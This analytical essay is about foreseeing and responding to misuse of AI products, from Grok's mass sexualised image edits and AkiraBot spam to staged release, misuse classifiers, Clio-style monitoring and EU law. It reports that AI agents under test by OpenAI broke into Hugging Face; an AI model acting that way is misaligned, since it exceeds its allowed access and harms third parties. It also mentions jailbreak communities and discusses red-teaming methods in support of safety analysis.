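The surge came in late December, by a slightly different route. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and the altered picture then appeared publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

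Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, estimated 65 per cent, or about three million, from a random sample of 20,000. Its count included men and children, as well as revealing clothes such as swimwear. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period and reports that 53 per cent of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. The three results agree fairly well, given their different definitions and dates.

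The most widely quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an uncertain estimate, although Vergnolle (2026) calls it a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, scaled its results up to a total of 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen that range. Even 19,000 would be appalling, and the uncertainty doesn't affect whether xAI should have acted.

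None of the counts could measure consent directly. But AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, so most users were presumably not editing pictures of themselves. It also found that plain requests were enough, so users did not need to get round a safeguard. Some people did jailbreak Grok, and 404 Media reported in January on a Telegram channel devoted to doing so, but most of the misuse on X involved no jailbreak.

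xAI and X, which have the same owner, responded in stages. Musk announced on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which left the feature as it was and put the responsibility on users. On 8 or 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The following week it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people into revealing clothes. By 13 and 14 January the share of images showing minimal clothing had dropped below 10 per cent, AI Forensics found. An effective restriction was evidently possible within days. It did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

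Regulators moved quickly at first. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) began a formal inquiry that covers whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service. The inquiry reached its decision phase only in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users told it those people had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* is somewhat more encouraging. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the new filters had reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters.

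xAI had kept the Spicy option away from real photos in August, so somebody at the company had probably foreseen what would happen otherwise, and by then the warnings were public. In Winters (2026), *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, the Consumer Federation of America's AI director blames "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. Other evidence could suggest that nobody there had thought about the problem. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the European Union mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. xAI's internal discussions in December are not public, but the evidence fits Winters's explanation better than it fits ignorance.

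Campaigning groups send many warnings, and people forget those that come to nothing, as they forgot the farm journals' less successful suggestions. This warning deserves more credit than most because it named the product, the change and the result. The groups did not predict that users would request edits through public replies. This route probably made the harm far worse, because users could ask Grok's account to edit any photo on the network and a victim's acquaintances could see the edited image.

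Rival products suggest that the outcome was avoidable. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* points out that people had visibly abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less, and credits basic safeguards such as filtering requests. But those tools don't post their pictures on a social network, so some of the difference may come from abuse that outsiders haven't seen.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

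OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its drug slowly over about twelve hours. People who tampered with the original tablets could get the whole dose at once, and many became dependent or died. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, developed a tablet that was much harder to tamper with and had laboratories try to tamper with it, much as red teams try to misuse AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the new version in April 2010, and it replaced the old one that August.

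The FDA expected the reformulation to reduce snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but warned that people could still abuse the drug by swallowing too much of it. This forecast was right about OxyContin. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 per cent before the reformulation to 12.8 per cent 21 months after it.

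Heroin use among the people surveyed nearly doubled over the same period. The researchers interviewed some who had used both versions. Of these, 24 per cent had found a way to defeat the new tablet, and 66 per cent had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Across the country, heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015.

Other things were happening to the heroin market in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new tablet was responsible. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. Every state got the new tablet at once, but OxyContin misuse had been much more common in some than in others. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest, as one would expect if the tablet was driving people to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation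 of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, concluded that each opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death. A harder tablet may still keep some people from ever starting, but that benefit would take longer to appear.

The laboratories had compared the new tablet with the old one, but people already dependent on opioids were choosing between the new tablet and whatever else was for sale. Goldstein and Sastry ask whether anyone would bother to misuse a product, given the alternatives. The reverse question applies here, which is what people will do instead once they can't misuse the product.

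Each time AI developers tighten a refusal, some users will give up, others will reword the request, and others will move to an open-weight model with no refusals. Developers can't measure how many users do each by testing the refusal. The comparison with opioids probably exaggerates the problem, because dependence makes giving up extremely hard, whereas a man who wanted a picture of a colleague in a bikini may lose interest if it takes more than a minute. The decline on X after January is some evidence that users do lose interest, although nobody has shown how many of them moved to Grok's website or another company's tool.

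### What the counts of misuse show

Four well-documented products can't show what misuse usually looks like. The best-known attempt to find out, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), draws on 191 cases collected from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Nearly nine in ten involved people exploiting what an AI system can ordinarily do rather than attacking the system itself, and most needed very little technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person.

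Attacks were fewer, and researchers carried out most of them. A single case could involve several tactics, and of the 30 attack tactics that Marchal and colleagues list, 28 came from demonstrations or tests. They found only two real-world compromises, neither by a thief or a propagandist. In one, artists used a tool that invisibly alters their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission. In the other, someone adapted a model to give users an unrestricted chatbot.

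This count is historical, and the kinds of AI product have changed a good deal since, but it still helps in judging earlier forecasts. The most common goal was influencing public opinion, at 27 per cent, followed by making money from products and services at 21 per cent and fraud at 18 per cent. OpenAI's fears of 2020 look more justified given these figures than they did in 2022. However, the political share may be inflated because journalists find politics interesting and may report those cases more often.

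Media reports distort the picture of misuse, in some ways that Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. Successful covert operations don't get into the news, and neither do jailbreaks done at home and never mentioned to anyone. Less noticeable harms get less coverage. The study's search terms also included "deepfake", which may have brought in more stories about faked people.

The proportions of misuse types in press coverage can be misleading. If newspapers reported one in ten faked videos of politicians but only one in 10,000 faked expense receipts, 100 videos and 100,000 receipts would each produce ten reports. A researcher would conclude that the two fakes are equally common, and a forecaster who ranked misuse by press coverage would badly underrate the receipts. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so forecasters can't correct for them.

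Counting reports also hides the scale of each incident. Over nearly fifteen months, Marchal and colleagues recorded 24 cases of intimate images of adults made without consent and ten cases of sexual images of children. Grok's account later produced perhaps three million sexualised images in under two weeks. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers news reports about AI, has a single entry for this, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), just as it would for a story about one faked photograph.

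Newer counts increasingly start from users' posts instead of news reports. The Grok studies and OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment both did this. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of real people. The researchers collected the board's images and used software to pick out the explicit ones, then those that AI had generated or altered. The study cites earlier evidence that users are moving from celebrities to people they know. Journalists would mostly miss this change, because a faked picture of a classmate rarely makes the news unless the school or the police get involved.

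Unlike press reports, such counts have a denominator. AI Forensics could calculate what share of Grok's images were of a certain kind because it had collected them without filtering for content. But each count covers only one place, usually one that somebody had reason to suspect. Counts from a board for making sexual images can't be used to estimate how many ordinary users of an image generator try to make them. Nobody yet has a count of misuse across all AI products that a forecaster could use as a base rate.

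### Four kinds of failure

Set side by side, the cases went wrong in different ways:

| | Prediction | What happened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Political deception, probably in long texts | Medical spam and racist role-play, among much else | Ranked too low; some uses not imagined |
| GPT-4o | Possible emotional reliance, made worse by voice | Attachment in about 0.15% of users a week; voice made no difference | Ranked too low |
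| Grok's image editor | A torrent of deepfakes if xAI allowed real photos | Two to three million sexualised images in under two weeks | Foreseen and released anyway |
| OxyContin | Less snorting and injecting | Less abuse of OxyContin, more heroin deaths | Countered in a way that moved the harm |

These kinds of failure overlap. Apple foresaw that people might use AirTags for stalking but imagined the wrong victim, which is partly a failure of imagination and partly one of ranking. Four cases are also too few to show which failure is the most common.

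Better red teaming would help most with uses that nobody has imagined. Someone who moderated online forums might well have told OpenAI in 2020 that people would use GPT-3 for racist role-play. But a moderator given a list of political prompts to test would have spent the time on propaganda.

A larger red team would help less with ranking the risks. OpenAI's testers did find emotional attachment, and a larger team would mostly have found it again. The testers didn't know how many users would be affected after a year, and evidence about what people already do is a better guide to that. The relevant evidence was the contents of a spam folder in 2020 and people's existing use of other chatbots as companions in 2024.

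Ordinary red teaming can mislead when a safeguard shifts harm elsewhere. Testers who tried to defeat the new OxyContin tablet would have correctly reported that it was difficult. A developer could get a more useful answer by giving testers a goal and letting them choose the means. If a model refuses a request, the developer could ask testers how they would obtain the same thing by the next evening, using any product they liked. It could also ask people who know the users. Drug treatment workers might not have predicted how many people would die from heroin, but many would surely have expected some of their patients to switch to it.

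The warnings about xAI's feature were already public, so a red team could only have repeated them in more detail. Its report would have helped only if someone with the power to delay the feature had been required to read and answer it before release.

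## Releasing in stages, monitoring use and responding

Developers can change a feature most easily before release, when they know least about how people will use it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

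Companies that run AI models on their own computers can alter a chatbot overnight, but they still face both halves of the dilemma because users grow attached to features and other businesses build products on them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A company that has published a model's weights is in a worse position because it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

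### Releasing in stages

Staged release is one response to the Collingridge dilemma. The developer gives a system to a small group of users first and then to larger groups, so that problems appear while they affect only a few people.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then. However, anybody could download each version and run it privately, so a careful spammer could have used it without OpenAI knowing. To detect misuse, OpenAI had to rely on online discussions and on research by partner institutions. The staged release gave those partners time to study the model.

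In March 2024 OpenAI announced a tool much like the voice-copying app. It too needed only a 15-second sample. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that a small group of partners was testing the tool. They had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent and to tell listeners that the voices were synthetic. One partner, a hospital programme, used a video that a young patient had made for a school project to recreate the voice she had before she lost her fluent speech.

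A trial like this can show that a tool has valuable uses, but not how often the public would copy other people's voices without asking, because the partners had promised not to. It can also become a way to put off the decision. A year later, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI still hadn't released the tool.

A trial that is meant to reveal misuse needs ordinary users, and a lot of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a use of frequency *p* in *n* independent sessions, the developer needs the chance of missing it, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to be 5 per cent:

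*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Each tenfold increase in the trial therefore reveals uses that are ten times rarer:

| Sessions in the trial | Rarest use with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 sessions |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
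| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If people use the voice app about ten times a month, 30,000 of them would produce 300,000 sessions, but those sessions are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a swindler who uses the app only for swindling. Harmful use still makes up about 1 in 100,000 sessions, but a trial with 30,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including a swindler. The team would need 300,000 people, however many sessions each held.

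The team also has to recognise harmful use when it sees it. If it notices one harmful session in four, it needs four times as many sessions, or 1.2 million. A single sighting is also very weak evidence of how common the use is. Ten sightings would give a rough idea, but for a 95 per cent chance of at least that many, the trial would need nearly 1.6 million sessions, even if the team noticed every harmful one.

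Trials probably underestimate fraud, because someone planning it has little reason to join a waiting list that asks for their name when they can wait for the general release. Some uses, like the fake receipts, also spread only when users can see one another's results, so a small trial may end before anyone thinks of them.

### The objection that staged release experiments on the public

A use that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions will happen three times on average in 300,000 sessions. A team that plans a trial of this size to detect frauds on grandmothers is in effect planning for about three grandmothers to receive a fraudulent call. These women have no accounts and have not agreed to take part. A medical researcher who proposed exposing people to harm without their consent would have trouble getting approval from an ethics committee.

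Defenders of staged release can reply that a full release is also an experiment, with far more subjects. If a full release had 10 million sessions a day and the team took a week to notice the harm, there would be about 700 victims, compared with three in the staged release.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2016), treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and considers when such an experiment is acceptable. His conditions include monitoring the effects, starting on a small scale, being able to stop, and informing the people involved. These conditions are reasonable, but the voice app's team could inform its users much more easily than it could inform their relatives.

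The arithmetic only helps if the team would recognise the three frauds, compensate the victims and be willing to stop. A company that has already announced a launch date may be unwilling to stop. The argument also fails for harms so severe that one case is too many. Developers should not release a model to 30,000 people to find out whether one of them can use it to make a biological weapon. For such harms, they have to rely on testing the model's abilities under controlled conditions, which has all the weaknesses of red teaming.

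### What the law counts as foreseeable

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The phrase covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate abuse. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of such misuse. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

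One new rule that depends on foreseeing misuse already applies. The EU's ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after Grok's users digitally undressed strangers on X. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

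A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material. It can also break the ban with a general-purpose image editor if both of these are true:

1. Without major technical changes, the system can produce the material repeatedly, and this was reasonably foreseeable.
2. The system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent the material reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

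This standard is fairly demanding. A provider can't rely on its terms of service as a defence, since it has to expect some users to ignore them. Under the regulation's preamble, it must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards. The provider also has to respond to misuse after release, so a good forecast isn't enough. But one freak result would not break the ban, and under the preamble safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of the material.

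The ban could affect the voice app's team, because the regulation covers audio and its preamble mentions the realistic depiction of a person's voice. If someone used a copy of a colleague's voice to read out a sexual scene, the result might fall under the ban. None of the eight uses the team derived from Akrich's four forms was sexual, so the team would have learned about a foreseeable misuse from the law instead of from its own list.

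A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. Someone who retouches holiday photos with a badly protected editor does nothing illegal, even though the editor's provider may have broken the law.

The ban is less clear about open-weight models. The Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to banned ones, as Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish internet-rights group. Someone who adapts a model to undress people and offers it as a finished tool can therefore break the law. It is uncertain whether publishing the weights alone could also break it. Under the regulation's preamble, release strategy matters only in judging which corrections are reasonable.

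Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a voice app with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

Jarovsky also explains that a grace period ended on the same day for providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They must now mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as providers of new systems have had to do since August.

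In the United States, the most detailed official advice is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published a second draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. The draft acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate how people might misuse a general-purpose model, because they can apply it in fields its developer never considered. It recommends comparing a new model with similar ones already in use, and considering limited releases that provide evidence without much risk. It also recommends leaving a margin of safety, much as Goldstein and Sastry suggest.

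The draft covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. It includes intimate images made without consent, but a false expense claim would probably not qualify, and emotional attachment to a chatbot is not deliberate misuse. A company could therefore follow every recommendation and still miss most of what its users did with a new feature. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, welcomed the clearer scope but observed that the guidance doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

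### California's lawsuit

American courts may decide what an AI developer should have foreseen. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because AI agents the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect the public, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that every major AI company has it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

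The dispute in this case is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen what its own agents would do. No customer had repurposed anything, so a ruling might have little bearing on cases of fake receipts or copied voices. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 is more relevant because it concerns the public's use of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence and strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful.

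In negligence cases, American courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. This makes foreseeability easier to establish than engineers might expect. A court could find that Minitel's planners should have expected people to chat, even if nobody could have predicted the trick with the help channel.

Judges and juries also decide after the event, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A dated list of uses, with reasons for the ranking, might protect a developer from this bias by showing what looked likely at the time. It might equally help the plaintiffs, as a frank script for the AirTag could help the people suing Apple.

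### Monitoring, from classifiers to threat reports

Once a feature is public, the developer can look at what people do with it. Companies usually begin with classifiers, programs that score each request or answer for signs of a known kind of misuse. The main difficulty is that most use is harmless. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions in a day are harmful. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag 90 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, and no company could have people read every flagged session.

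NIST's guidance therefore suggests checking in tiers, with cheap automatic methods first and human review last. If a slower, more careful program rejects 99 per cent of the false flags and keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones, staff are left with about 1,080 sessions, of which 81 are harmful. They could read those in a day, but the automatic checks would have missed 19 of the original 100 harmful sessions.

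A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse that somebody has taught it to recognise. To discover new uses, a company has to look at what people are doing without deciding beforehand what to look for, and reading private conversations would be a serious intrusion. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to get round this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
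2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and uses them to sort the conversations into groups.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a description.
4. The tool discards groups that are too small, checks the descriptions for private information, and arranges the groups under broader headings.

Analysts then see a map of topics and how common each one is. In a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the most common uses included writing software, studying and business tasks. People also used it to interpret dreams, solve crosswords and prepare for disasters, which perhaps nobody had anticipated. When Tamkin and colleagues tried Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing, though real conversations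 are presumably messier.

Clio has also revealed misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one case, a network of accounts was producing text to push websites up search results, and the requests looked suspicious only because there were so many similar ones. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

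The privacy protection can hide rare uses. A use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million. Clio might discard such a small group or merge it into a larger one, in which case one man planning to copy his former partner's voice would never appear on the map. Grouping works well for finding habits that many people share, but a company still needs classifiers and complaints to find rare individual harms.

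When activity looks suspicious, investigators try to identify who is responsible by comparing accounts' payment details, timing and wording, and by looking for the results of the activity elsewhere on the internet. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that proved to be a spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

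Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish threat reports about such cases. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks in about twenty months. Other companies can use these reports to recognise the same people, and forecasters can use them as examples of real misuse. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and it has good reasons to prefer reporting foreign spies it caught over minor domestic misuse it missed. The count also includes only successful investigations, so a rise could mean more misuse or more investigators.

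### Four months of AkiraBot

The AkiraBot program shows how long ordinary misuse can last before a developer acts. Delamotte and Walter (2025), researchers at the security company SentinelOne, describe in *AkiraBot* how it sent advertisements through the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites, offering to improve their search rankings. An OpenAI model wrote a different message for each business, so filters that look for repeated text were less likely to stop the messages.

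According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* (2025), records the spammers left on a server showed that their messages got through to more than 80,000 websites between September 2024 and January 2025, or roughly 650 a day, and failed at about 11,000. OpenAI disabled the spammers' access after the researchers reported their findings to it.

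OpenAI knew that spam was a risk, since it had written about GPT-3 and spammers in 2022, but the spam was hard to detect. Writing a friendly marketing message to a plumber is an ordinary use of the model, and 650 such requests a day would be lost among those of honest advertisers. A tool like Clio might have found the pattern sooner, since the network Anthropic found was doing much the same thing, but nobody has tested this on AkiraBot's messages.

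Unlike OpenAI, the researchers could see where the messages went. Website owners who received one knew at once that it was spam. If there had been an easy way to report it to the company whose model wrote it, OpenAI might have heard within days, but few owners could have told which company that was. NIST's guidance recommends channels for reporting misuse and rewards for people who find weaknesses. Both would probably work better if recipients knew where to complain.

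### What monitoring cannot see

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers without sending anything to the developer. The developer can follow forums, and the sites that distribute models can count downloads and remove versions adapted for abuse, but neither can count harmful sessions. A fall in misuse of a company's own chatbot may therefore mean only that people have switched to other models, as many OxyContin users switched to other drugs.

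Even with a hosted model, a developer often sees only part of how its output is used. For example, it may see that someone generated an image of a receipt without seeing the expense claim it was attached to. If another company has built an app on the model, the developer may see the app's requests without knowing who the app's users are. A scammer may write a letter with one company's chatbot, copy a voice with another's and find a phone number with a search engine, so no single company sees the fraud. Some business customers also insist that developers keep no record of their requests, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality.

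Shared reports could fill some of these gaps, but the practice is still immature. NIST (2026) reviewed research and held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, and found repeated calls for more guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident tracking. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses "SI" for super intelligence, lists work still to be done, including clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that use their models, and users. In a case like AkiraBot, each of them could have assumed that somebody else was monitoring for misuse.

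### Blocking

A company that finds an unplanned use can block it, tolerate it, redesign the feature or adopt the use as its own.

Blocking means refusing the requests or banning the people who make them. It is usually the quickest response, and the only one anyone seriously proposes for sexual images of children. For uses that are mostly harmless, it can turn away many legitimate users for each abuser it stops. If ten out of every 1,000 requests for a picture of a receipt come from fraudsters, refusing them all prevents ten frauds but also rejects 990 legitimate requests. This is worthwhile only if preventing one fraud matters more than fulfilling 99 legitimate requests. If half of the fraudsters switch to another tool, that number rises to 198.

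Account bans are more precise, but the company has to catch someone first, and a banned user can often open another account. A mistaken ban may also cut off someone who depends on the service for work.

A developer that publishes its weights can do neither, so it has to weaken the model before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The released model was still far more capable of hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

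The advantage of this kind of blocking is that every downloaded copy includes it. But other people can train a copy on the missing material, and those who need the same knowledge to defend their systems lose it too. A fall of 9.5 points on one test doesn't show how many attacks the change will prevent. It could prevent very few if 81 per cent is already enough for most attackers.

The most drastic way to block misuse is not to release a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of its most capable new models until its misuse filters improve. Such a pause hurts customers who have legitimate work for the model, and it will prevent less misuse if a competitor releases something similar in the meantime.

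The pause also brings back Collingridge's problem. Anthropic can test its filters with red teams and records of how people used earlier models, but it can't find out how the public will misuse a new model until the public has it. At some point it will have to release one to a limited group and watch how they use it, or accept that it is guessing. Withholding a model also doesn't remove every danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

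### Tolerating

OpenAI tolerated the fake receipts described in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new image generator is really good at faking receipts* (2025). A spokesperson told the publication that the company wanted to give users as much creative freedom as possible, and that people might use such pictures to teach financial literacy. She added that the pictures carried metadata identifying them as ChatGPT's work. Anyone can remove this metadata by taking a screenshot.

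The trouble with toleration is that employers pay for the fraud while the developer loses almost nothing. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, had found that AI-generated receipts made up about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none the year before. AppZen has an interest in alarming its customers, and some of those employees would have forged a receipt by other means. Even so, such a large rise in a year suggests that the easier method attracted people.

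Even so, OpenAI did not have to refuse every request for a receipt, because employers can check a claim against a card payment, which no picture can fake. Allowing a misuse is easier to defend when the people it harms can protect themselves with little effort, provided that somebody warns them. It is harder to defend when the target is a grandmother, who has no equivalent of a card statement to check.

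### Redesigning

A developer who redesigns a feature tries to keep it useful while making it harder to misuse. Apple did this when it made AirTags louder and warned people sooner. The voice app's team could stop new accounts from exporting audio for a week, which would hardly bother a newsletter writer but would be a nuisance to a swindler who expects to lose each account within days. It could also start every recording with a spoken notice that the voice is synthetic. Unlike an on-screen label or a hidden mark, a spoken notice would reach someone listening on a landline.

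Both changes have drawbacks. A patient who speaks through the app would have to disclose that his voice is artificial every time he ordered a coffee, so the team would need an exception, and scammers would apply for it too. Scammers could also cut the notice from the recording. Redesign also takes longer than blocking, and people continue to be harmed in the meantime, as they were in the more than two years between the first AirTags and automatic alerts on Android phones.

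A team can block a use while it redesigns the feature. It should decide beforehand when to lift the block, because people will be reluctant to reopen a feature that has been in the news.

### Adopting

Some unplanned uses are better than the planned one. Landaret's team adopted chat on Gretel within months, while American telephone companies took far longer to advertise the telephone for conversation. A developer that adopts an unplanned use can support it properly, earn money from it and no longer have to police customers for it.

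When a company builds a feature around something users already do, it also removes the effort that had kept the practice small. Twitter's early users shared each other's messages by copying the text and typing "RT" in front of it. The company turned this habit into a button in 2009. Chris Wetherell, who led the work, told BuzzFeed News ten years later that he regretted it. Copying a message by hand had given people a moment to think, and the button let them spread abuse and falsehoods without that pause. Twitter had only made an existing use easier, much as Gretel's staff had done with one user's trick.

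Before adopting a use, a developer should therefore estimate what would happen if a hundred times as many people took it up. The voice app's team might find that families are using old recordings to recreate the voices of relatives who have lost their speech. Making this an official service, with staff to check each application, would help the people who need the app most. But the team would also have to judge requests from children who want to hear a dead parent, and from people who falsely claim to be in that position. A small trial with a speech clinic would be a sensible start, since the therapists know their patients and the team could still close the service if it turned out badly.
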